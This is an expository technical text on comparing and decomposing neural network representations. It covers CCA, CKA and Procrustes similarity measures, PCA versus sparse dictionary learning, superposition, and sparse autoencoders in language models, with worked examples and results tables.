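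With this measure, which they call projection-weighted CCA, Morcos and colleagues studied networks that had memorised their training data. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. In early layers, networks were about equally similar within each group. In later layers, the networks with correct labels resembled each other much more than those with shuffled labels did. The networks with shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to the networks with correct labels, so each seemed to have memorised the images in its own way.

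Wider networks also resembled each other more than narrow ones did. Test accuracy correlated at −0.96 with the distance between networks, and the researchers suggest that similarity might predict accuracy without test data. But these networks differed in width, which could affect both similarity and accuracy, so the correlation may not hold for networks of the same size.

They confirmed that lower layers also settle first in recurrent language models. In a deeper model, the pattern changed noticeably when they used an unweighted average, so a conclusion about how networks learn can depend on how the average is weighted.

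### Too many units for the data

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises a more basic problem. It proves that a score unaffected by invertible linear transformations can't distinguish between layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided each layer's activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent. Weighted sums of such a layer's units can produce any list of outputs, one per input. So for any two such layers X and Y with the same number of units, some invertible matrix turns X into Y, and the score must be the same for both, whatever they are compared with.

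CCA can find substantial correlations between unrelated layers even when there are more inputs than units. Suppose two layers of 512 units output unrelated random noise. With n inputs, the average squared CCA correlation between them is about 512/(n − 1), which is 0.05 with 10,000 inputs, 0.5 with 1,025 and 1 with 513. SVCCA reduces this problem by lowering the number of directions, but only if a few directions hold most of the variance.

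Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the size of a direction is meaningful. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, and scale affects training, as in the linear networks that learned their strongest modes first. But CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones.

Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), goes back to comparing inputs. In its linear form, CKA takes the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs, XXᵀ for one layer and YYᵀ for the other. It treats each table as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two:

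CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a layer or multiplying all its activations by the same number makes no difference, but stretching it in one direction does. To see how CKA differs from CCA, let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances along the principal components of X and Y, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the inputs' scores on those components, scaled to length 1. Then

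CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²).

The average squared CCA correlation is Σ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² divided by the number of directions in the smaller layer. It contains the same dot products but not the variances.

We can try both on the layer that represented man, woman, king and queen, where royalty had a variance of 4 and gender a variance of 1. The table compares this layer with four others.

| Other layer | Average CCA correlation | Linear CKA |
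|---|---|---|
| The same layer, rotated | 1 | 1 |
| Royalty and gender, equal variance | 1 | 0.86 |
| Royalty only | 1 | 0.97 |
| Gender only | 1 | 0.24 |

CCA doesn't distinguish between these layers. CKA does, but it gives a higher similarity score to the layer that doesn't encode gender than to the layer that encodes both properties equally strongly.

### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the measures could match layers between networks that had the same design but were trained from different seeds. They trained ten such networks. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. They ran this test on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and on a transformer trained to translate English into German. In the transformer, they recorded activations at four points within each layer, and the table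 gives the lowest and highest results. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the average of the correlations and the average of their squares as the standard ways to summarise CCA, and both appear here.

| Measure | Correct layer, convolutional network (%) | Correct layer, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
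| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 to 89.5 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |

On the convolutional network, linear CKA was almost always right, while the CCA measures did about as well as guessing among nine layers, or worse. None of the other SVD thresholds tried for SVCCA revealed the network's layers.

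On the transformer, however, projection-weighted CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The transformer's layers all have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens, so data was plentiful. The convolutional network's layers differ greatly in size, and larger layers tend to get higher CCA scores by chance, which may explain much of the failure. The case against CCA is therefore strongest for large layers with little data, and for layers of different sizes.

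Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to study how depth affects a plain convolutional network. The network's average accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, but fell to 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, more than half the layers were nearly identical to the last one according to CKA. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA also showed that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had similar early layers.

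CKA needs plenty of data too. For the two layers of random noise, linear CKA with n inputs is about 512/(n + 512), which is still 0.33 with 1,025 inputs. The dot product of an input with itself is positive in both tables, so the tables resemble each other. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a corrected version that sets these entries to zero. Researchers can compute it in small batches when a whole dataset's activations don't fit in memory. For the image models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version that gives more weight to each image's close neighbours needed 30,000.

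### The blind spots of CKA

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, require a good similarity measure to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes.

Projection-weighted CCA did badly on the second requirement. In pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, layer 7 of one model was, by this measure, further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better.

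To test the first requirement, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear probe to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from what was left. They called a change detectable when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. The CKA distance passed this threshold when they had deleted 97% of the components, and the probe's accuracy had by then dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The projection-weighted CCA distance passed it when they had deleted about 55%, and accuracy was still 75%.

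The table for the four words suggests why. CKA multiplies variances together, so weak components count for little, and deleting gender lowers CKA by only 0.03. Ding and colleagues recommend an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance. It scales both layers to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the remaining squared differences. If the two layers differ only in their singular values, the distance is the sum of the squared differences between those values. In the four-word example, the distance is 0.10 to the layer with equal variances, 0.21 to the layer with royalty only and 1.11 to the layer with gender only, on a scale from 0 to 2. By this measure, unlike CKA, the layer that lost gender is further away than the layer that kept both properties.

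Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure tracks differences in performance. They took the best-performing model or layer as a reference and correlated the others' distance from it with how much worse they performed. The table gives rank correlations for BERT models.

| What differs between the models or layers | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
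| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The results for fine-tuning seeds complicate the second requirement. The 100 models in that row did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Projection-weighted CCA tracked these differences best, so some of its sensitivity to the seed reflects real differences between models. No measure did well in the last two rows.

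In 2022 MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that CKA is sensitive to outliers and to shifts of part of the data, even when the classes remain equally easy to separate. They could also greatly change the CKA between two networks with little effect on the networks' behavior.

Massive activations are an obvious source of such outliers. In an earlier example, a layer had variances of 99 for a unit with an outlier at one token, 4 for royalty and 1 for gender. Suppose a second layer has the same outlier at the same token, but its other two units, with the same variances, are completely unrelated to royalty and gender. Linear CKA between the layers is

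99² / (99² + 4² + 1²) = 0.998.

The average CCA correlation in this example is only 0.33, because the outlier is just one of three directions. CKA would be close to 0 without the outlier token, so a high CKA between two layers of a language model may show only that both have a massive activation at the first token. Recomputing CKA without that token is a simple check.

### No measure wins everywhere

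Despite these faults, CKA is among the most widely used measures for comparing networks, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). The choice between SVCCA and CKA sometimes makes little difference. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used both measures on three tasks, and each grouped the networks by architecture.

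*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 measures and 14 architectures for images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues, and check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. For another three, the researchers trained groups of networks differently and checked whether a measure rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how often the training data contain an artificial clue to the answer, or how much the researchers altered the training inputs. The sixth checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

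The table shows results from three of the tests for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. In the random-label and artificial-clue tests, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. In the layer-order test, the score is a rank correlation.

| Measure | Random labels: BERT | Random labels: ResNet18 | Artificial clues: BERT | Artificial clues: ResNet18 | Order of layers: BERT | Order of layers: ResNet18 |
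|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Weighted CCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. SVCCA didn't stand out in any of the three, and the CCA measures generally did worse than measures that align two layers or compare tables of similarities between inputs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, was the best measure for images. It measures how much each input's nearest neighbours in one layer overlap with its nearest neighbours in the other.

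Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the question, and suggest CKA or the related distance correlation for language models. Even a well-chosen measure can miss important differences. In the BERT example, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 at separating models by the extent to which their training data contained the artificial clue. A model that relies on such a clue can fail when the clue is missing, yet its last layer may look much like that of a model that never learned to use it.

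## From principal components to sparse dictionaries

A similarity score sums up a whole layer in one number. To find out what the layer represents, a researcher needs individual directions, and PCA is the simplest way to get them without labels. But PCA returns at most one component per unit, and a layer may represent more features (properties that each have their own direction) than it has units. In that case, PCA can't find them all, even with unlimited data and no noise.

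### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features along the directions

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart. Every input has exactly one of the features, always with a strength of 1, and all three are equally common. The activation vectors are then just these three points, and their mean is zero. Unit 1 has variance (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, unit 2 has variance (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5, and their covariance is (0 − 0.43 + 0.43)/3 = 0.

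The covariance matrix is therefore 0.5 times the identity. The variance is the same in every direction, so any two perpendicular axes qualify as principal components, but they can't both lie along features that are 120 degrees apart. Two components reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. More data wouldn't help either, because PCA uses only the covariance matrix. Four features pointing up, down, left and right would produce the same matrix, as would five features in a regular pentagon.

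The activations contain more information than their covariance matrix. If we allow three directions at any angles and minimize the sum of the absolute values of each activation's coefficients, the best directions are f₁, f₂ and f₃. Each activation then needs a single coefficient of 1. On the units' axes, f₂ needs the coefficients −0.5 and 0.87, whose absolute values add up to 1.37. The average of this sum over the three activations is 1.24, and no rotation of the axes makes it smaller.

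We can also show that no other three directions do as well. If x = Σ cⱼdⱼ and every direction dⱼ has length 1, then

‖x‖ ≤ Σ |cⱼ| ‖dⱼ‖ = Σ |cⱼ|,

because the straight line to x is never longer than a path made of several steps. The three activations have length 1, so their coefficients must add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if every step lies along x itself. A dictionary that achieves this for all three activations has to contain f₁, f₂ and f₃, apart from their signs.

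### The dictionary-learning objective

PCA with k components finds the matrix V, with k perpendicular columns of length 1, that minimises

Σ ‖x − VVᵀx‖²

over all activations x. Dictionary learning minimises

Σ (‖x − Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ‖² + α Σⱼ |cⱼ|), with ‖dⱼ‖ = 1,

where each activation has its own coefficients cⱼ and all activations share the directions dⱼ. The number α sets the price of using a direction. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lengthen them and shrink the coefficients, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

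| | PCA | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Angles between directions | 90 degrees | Any |
| Number of directions | At most the number of units | The researcher's choice, usually more than the number of units |
| Coefficients | Usually all nonzero | Mostly zero, and often never negative |
| Computing the coefficients | One dot product each | A separate optimisation for each activation, or a trained network |
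| Solution | Unique, unless variances are equal | Depends on α, the number of directions and often the starting point |

Like principal component analysis, sparse dictionary learning treats an activation as a weighted sum of directions and measures squared error. A dictionary may therefore split a structure such as the circle of weekdays into several separate directions.

The penalty shrinks the coefficients. If the activation is f₁ and the dictionary contains f₁, the loss for a coefficient c is (1 − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2 the coefficient is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too short even though its direction is right.

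Sparse coding also depends on few features being active at once. The sum of f₁ and f₂ is (0.5, 0.87), which is −f₃. If coefficients can be negative, −1 times f₃ is a sparser description of this activation than the correct one, which has two coefficients of 1. Requiring coefficients to be zero or more rules out the wrong description. But if all three features are active, the activation is zero, and no method can distinguish that from an input with none of them. And if f₁ and f₂ often occur together, a dictionary with room for a fourth direction may include their sum as a separate entry, because the sum then needs one coefficient instead of two. The number of entries in a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many features the network has.

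### Edges in photographs

The method came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They took small patches of nature photographs and searched for a set of patterns that could rebuild each patch using only a few patterns at a time. The patterns they found were local, oriented edges, much like those the cells respond to.

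By contrast, most principal components of such patches are waves that extend across the whole patch. As with the circle of months, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are, and PCA turns any such pattern of similarity into waves. Correlations between pairs of pixels don't record edges, because an edge involves many pixels at once. In 1997 Olshausen and Field extended their method to more patterns than there are pixels.

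Independent component analysis (ICA) lies between principal component analysis and sparse dictionary learning. It looks for directions whose projections are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated, as projections on different principal components are. In practice, ICA usually searches for projections whose distribution is as far from normal as possible. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so a direction that mixes several features usually looks more normal than one that follows a single feature.

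The square of four words illustrates the difference. Royalty and gender both had scores of −1 and 1, and PCA could not determine the axes. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, is 3 for a normal distribution. It is 1 along the royalty and gender axes. Along the diagonal from man to queen, the four words project to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the kurtosis is 2. Kurtosis is furthest from 3 along the royalty and gender axes, so ICA finds both.

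In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reported that ICA of natural images also gives edges. But standard ICA returns no more directions than there are dimensions, and these directions are at right angles once the data have been rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. It doesn't solve the problem of three features in two dimensions, where even the kurtosis is the same (1.5) in every direction.

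### Sparse word vectors

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews language research that used ICA and sparse coding to make word vectors easier to interpret. Several of the studies it covers used a word intrusion test, in which people try to spot a low-scoring intruder among the words that score highest on one dimension. If they can, the dimension probably has a recognisable meaning.

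In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues compared SVD with a form of sparse coding that allows no negative coefficients. When shown words from one dimension plus an intruder, people picked out the word that didn't belong 46% of the time for the 300 SVD dimensions and 92% of the time for the sparse ones. The two sets of vectors predicted human behavior and brain scans about equally well. So the sparse vectors were much easier to interpret, although they apparently contained little extra information.

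Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to existing word vectors, including GloVe, in 2015. Accuracy on the intrusion test rose from 57% for the original dimensions to 71% for the sparse ones, and agreement among the people taking it rose from 70% to 77%. The gain is smaller than Murphy's, but the baseline was the vectors' original dimensions, which nobody expects to mean anything in particular. In 2017, several years before the well-known sparse autoencoders for language models, Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on GloVe and word2vec vectors and got higher scores than Faruqui's method.

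Sparse coding also offered a way to deal with ambiguous words. Deerwester and colleagues had noted in 1990 that a word like "bank" gets a single vector that averages its meanings. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, building on their random-walk model of text, argued that this vector is a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that sparse coding can recover the senses from it. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, give this example of such a sum:

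apple = 0.09 dessert + 0.11 organism + 0.16 fruit + 0.22 mobile and IT + 0.42 other.

There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum, so the vector for "apple" alone is not enough to identify the word's senses. The vectors for other words narrow the choice, because the direction for fruit must also help reconstruct "pear" and "plum".

SVD can also find directions for such groups of words if someone supplies the groups. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, started from lists of words in known categories and found that each category's vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Sparse coding doesn't require these lists, but a person then has to work out what each direction means.

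### One dictionary for all of BERT

Yun and colleagues moved from word vectors to the activations of BERT, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. They learned a single dictionary for all the layers because they expected directions from early layers to persist in the residual stream. Their training alternated between finding the coefficients for fixed directions and adjusting the directions for fixed coefficients. They also gave common words less weight, so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate the dictionary.

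One direction responded to the word "left". At the input to the first layer, its largest coefficients came from uses of the word in several senses, but by layer 4 they all came from the verb, as in "his employees left". Yun and colleagues used this one coefficient to predict whether "left" was a verb in a hand-labeled collection of texts.

| Method | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Older part-of-speech tagger | 94.1 |
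| BERT trained further as a tagger | 96.3 |
| One dictionary coefficient at layer 4 | 96.5 |

(The F1 score combines the share of predicted verbs that are correct with the share of actual verbs found.) The comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because the taggers have to label every word and the last classifier handled only "left". Even so, one unlabeled direction separates the two uses impressively well.

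Other directions represented longer patterns. One responded to conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Such conversions made up none of its 200 strongest examples at layers 4 and 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another responded to strings of adjectives, as in "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Its coefficient was 9.5 for the original sentence and 8.2 after the researchers replaced the adjectives with negative ones. It fell to 5.3 when they masked most of the adjectives, and was 0 for an unrelated sentence. So this direction seems to depend more on the grammatical pattern than on whether the adjectives are positive.

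These tests vary the input and look at the coefficient, much as Elman did with his principal components. Yun and colleagues didn't change the activations along a direction to see how the model would respond. They report that BERT's individual units made little sense, but they didn't compare their dictionary with PCA, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from sparsity.

### Why a network would use superposition

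None of this explains why a network should store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of features, most of them zero. The network compresses it to a shorter list of activations h = Wx and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature.

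Suppose the columns of W are the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and b is zero. The matrix WᵀW holds their dot products, which are 1 for a direction with itself and −0.5 for two different ones. If only the first feature is active, with x = (1, 0, 0), then WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two values of −0.5 are interference, meaning nonzero values for features that aren't active. ReLU sets them to zero, so the output equals x.

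The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and ignore the third. The table compares the squared errors when every feature is either 0 or 1.

| Active features | All three stored, with ReLU | All three stored, no ReLU | Third feature ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.5 | 1 if it is the third, otherwise 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 if the third is among them, otherwise 0 |
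| Three | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average errors for the three columns are

1.5p² + 1.5p³, 1.5p + 1.5p², and p.

Without ReLU, storing all three is always worse than ignoring one, but with ReLU it is better whenever p is below about 0.46. Superposition therefore requires both a non-linear function and features that are often absent.

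The trained networks behaved the same way. The linear version always kept the most important features and dropped the rest, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as essentially doing PCA. With ReLU and five features in two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Layers with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

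The network traded off between two strategies, PCA and superposition. When two features a and b always occurred together and the network had too little room for both, it stored their principal component (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference. The less sparse the features were, the more such pairs merged, until the solution was equivalent to PCA. If there was enough room, features that occurred together got perpendicular directions, even in a network where other features overlapped. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if real networks do this too, PCA could be reliable on narrow sets of inputs, where only one such group of features is active. They didn't think this would be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

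Outside groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI successfully repeated the basic experiments. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found in similar toy networks that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, changes the amount of superposition. But the features in these experiments are artificial, and the researchers chose how sparse to make them. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Their main evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect. Many units in those networks respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

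"Toy Models of Superposition" describes two basic remedies, which could be combined. One is to train networks without superposition, which would probably make them perform worse. The other is to search for the feature directions of an ordinary network after training. The paper calls this a fairly standard sparse coding problem, but an enormous one. For a large language model, it might mean factorising a table of the activations of millions of units on billions of tokens, using perhaps a thousand times as many directions as units.

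### Sparse autoencoders against the older methods

Yun and colleagues had to run a separate optimisation for every activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces it with a single step:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc,

where the rows of M are the dictionary's directions and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the example with three features, if the rows are f₁, f₂ and f₃ and b is zero, the activation f₁ gives Mx = (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is f₁. This is the calculation from the toy network in reverse order. The toy network compresses features into activations and restores them, while the autoencoder expands activations into features and compresses them again.

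In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders on the AI Alignment Forum. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues credit the report with showing experimentally that this kind of training can recover the true features behind a dataset. They then applied the method to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

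They also tested it against older methods. For each direction, GPT-4 read five text fragments on which the direction's value was highest and described what it responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's values on five other high-value fragments and five random ones. The direction's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so not every feature got a useful description.

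The researchers scored 150 directions per method in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream for how interpretable they were. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher on average than principal components, ICA directions, single units and random directions. ICA, the best of the older methods, had caught up with the autoencoder by layer 4, although it was trained on less data, about 4 million activations, because it converged slowly. In the final layer, the autoencoder was hardly better than the alternatives. Single units were no easier to interpret than random directions.

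PCA ranks directions by variance, which had a correlation of only 0.02 with interpretability among the autoencoder's own features. The correlation was higher for skew (0.20) and kurtosis (0.15), which measure departures from a normal distribution. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 0.19 and 0.24.) All of these correlations are weak, but they suggest that variance has little to do with whether people can interpret a direction, which helps to explain why PCA did poorly.

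Features also scored well in dictionaries with fewer directions than the layer has dimensions, so the higher scores can't depend on having more directions than PCA. Sparsity and not requiring the directions to be orthogonal seem to matter more, at least for this measure. Enlarging the dictionary mainly improves how accurately it reconstructs the activations.

The scoring may disadvantage PCA somewhat. Both ends of a component can have a meaning, as with the one that ran from ghosts to consultants, but a description based on its highest values covers only one end. Most of the fragments were also ones to which the feature responded most strongly. When Cunningham and colleagues scored only random fragments, all scores fell, but the autoencoder still scored higher, especially in early layers.

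Their second test was an intervention and didn't depend on descriptions. It used indirect object identification, with sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers ran a second sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded its coefficients c̄, and changed the activations for the first sentence by

x ← x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ,

adding up over a chosen set of features. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence, and did the same with principal components. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the autoencoder needed fewer features than PCA needed components, and smaller changes to the activations, to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, so the benefit probably came from sparsity.

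PCA does have one advantage here, because changing all its components reproduces the second sentence's activations exactly, while the autoencoder leaves out whatever it failed to reconstruct. The dictionaries with the strongest sparsity penalties never got as close to the target as the others. These omissions can make the model's predictions much worse. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones.

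Cunningham and colleagues also found no obvious best value for α. As they increased it, the features became sparser and the reconstruction worse, with no sudden change to mark a natural stopping point. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations. The method worked less well on the outputs of units inside the MLPs. With twice as many features as units there, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active often enough to score.

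A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a similar study of a single-layer transformer. According to a summary of the same name by Anthropic, where they worked, they divided a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Both studies describe the result as an improvement on single units. Only later evaluations compared sparse autoencoders with the older linear tools across a wide range of tasks.

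### Who built on whom

Klindt and colleagues list most of this work in one table, which starts with SVD of word counts in 1989 and ends with sparse autoencoders. But similar methods don't prove that one group learned from another.

Some of the links are well documented. Yun and colleagues, who include Olshausen, cite Faruqui's and Arora's work on word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the mathematical problem and Elhage and colleagues for the superposition hypothesis. They describe Yun's approach as similar to theirs and say that Sharkey's report motivated their work.

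The connection to word vectors is weaker. Elhage and colleagues mention king − man + woman as evidence that features are directions, and cite Olshausen and Field on why natural features are sparse. They don't cite Faruqui's work, Arora's paper on word senses or Yun's dictionary for BERT. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun but not Faruqui or Arora, so Yun is the only link in their references. Arora's idea that a vector is a sparse sum of senses closely resembles superposition, but the two ideas may well have developed separately.

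Sparse autoencoders also follow from PCA more logically than historically. Elhage and colleagues started from the problem of single units that respond to several unrelated things, rather than from the limits of PCA. They described PCA as essentially what a linear network does, and as a strategy that works better than superposition when features are strongly correlated. Cunningham and colleagues used PCA and ICA as baselines.

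## Linear tools and sparse autoencoders on the same tasks

Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with PCA on two small language models. In later studies of larger models and more tasks, the best method depends on the task. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations much more accurately than PCA. But when a researcher can already name the concept, a difference of means or a linear probe usually works better.

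### Rebuilding activations from 64 numbers

Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models. Each autoencoder's dictionary had four times as many directions as the layer had units. For every token, the autoencoder kept only the 64 largest coefficients, a rule called TopK that replaces the usual penalty on coefficient size.

They compared the autoencoders with two versions of PCA, one that uses the same 64 components for every token and one that picks the 64 components on which each token's projections are largest. Because massive activations give PC1 most of the variance in these models, the table shows the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside PC1. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than always returning the mean.

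| Model | PCA, same components for all tokens | PCA, components chosen per token | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The comparison slightly favors PCA, which is given PC1 as an extra component, while the autoencoder has to use some of its 64 coefficients to represent PC1. The autoencoder still outperforms PCA in every model.

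The Eckart-Young theorem guarantees that no fixed set of 64 directions could beat the first version of PCA on the data used to compute it. The autoencoder does better because it can use different directions for different tokens. Letting PCA do the same lowers its error in GPT-2 from 0.54 to 0.36. The rest of the improvement, from 0.36 to 0.14, comes from the autoencoder's dictionary, which has more directions, doesn't keep them at right angles, and was trained specifically for this task. Principal components are the best axes when every token uses the same ones, but other perpendicular axes might work better when each token uses a different subset. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap depends on having more directions than units.

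### What a dominant PC1 does to an autoencoder

Researchers usually report the FVU for all the variance together. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1).

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the total FVU on new text is 0.00037. The FVU outside PC1 is therefore about 0.00037/0.00112 = 0.33, which means the autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses about a third of the variance outside PC1.

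A dominant PC1 also affects which features appear to matter. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting its coefficient to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. They then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start and checked whether each feature had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in the new dictionary. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

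The cause is that TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are. Suppose PC1 points along (1, 0) and a token's activation is (100, 0). A dictionary could rebuild it with one feature along (1, 0) and a coefficient of 100. It could also use two features 60 degrees to either side of PC1, each with a coefficient of 100:

100 × (0.5, 0.87) + 100 × (0.5, −0.87) = (100, 0).

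Both solutions are exact. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, two such features can tilt away from PC1 in any direction, so each training run can produce a different pair. The paper calls such features "tiles".

The example also shows why tiles look so important. Deleting one of the two changes the reconstruction from (100, 0) to (50, 87). The model then receives 87 instead of 0 on the second axis, although neither feature represented anything on that axis. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, this caused 97.5% as much damage as deleting the whole features.

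A penalty on coefficient size should prevent tiles, because the two features' coefficients add up to 200 and the single feature needs only 100. The same inequality showed that a sparse dictionary recovers three features in two dimensions. With such a penalty added to TopK, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Autoencoders with only the older penalty, as in the 2023 studies, had recurrence rates of 95 to 100%.

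Delisle and Tan's main remedy combines the two methods. They compute PC1, subtract each activation's projection onto it, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the projection back to the reconstruction. Mu and Viswanath also removed top components but discarded them. Delisle and Tan restore PC1, which the language model needs to work properly.

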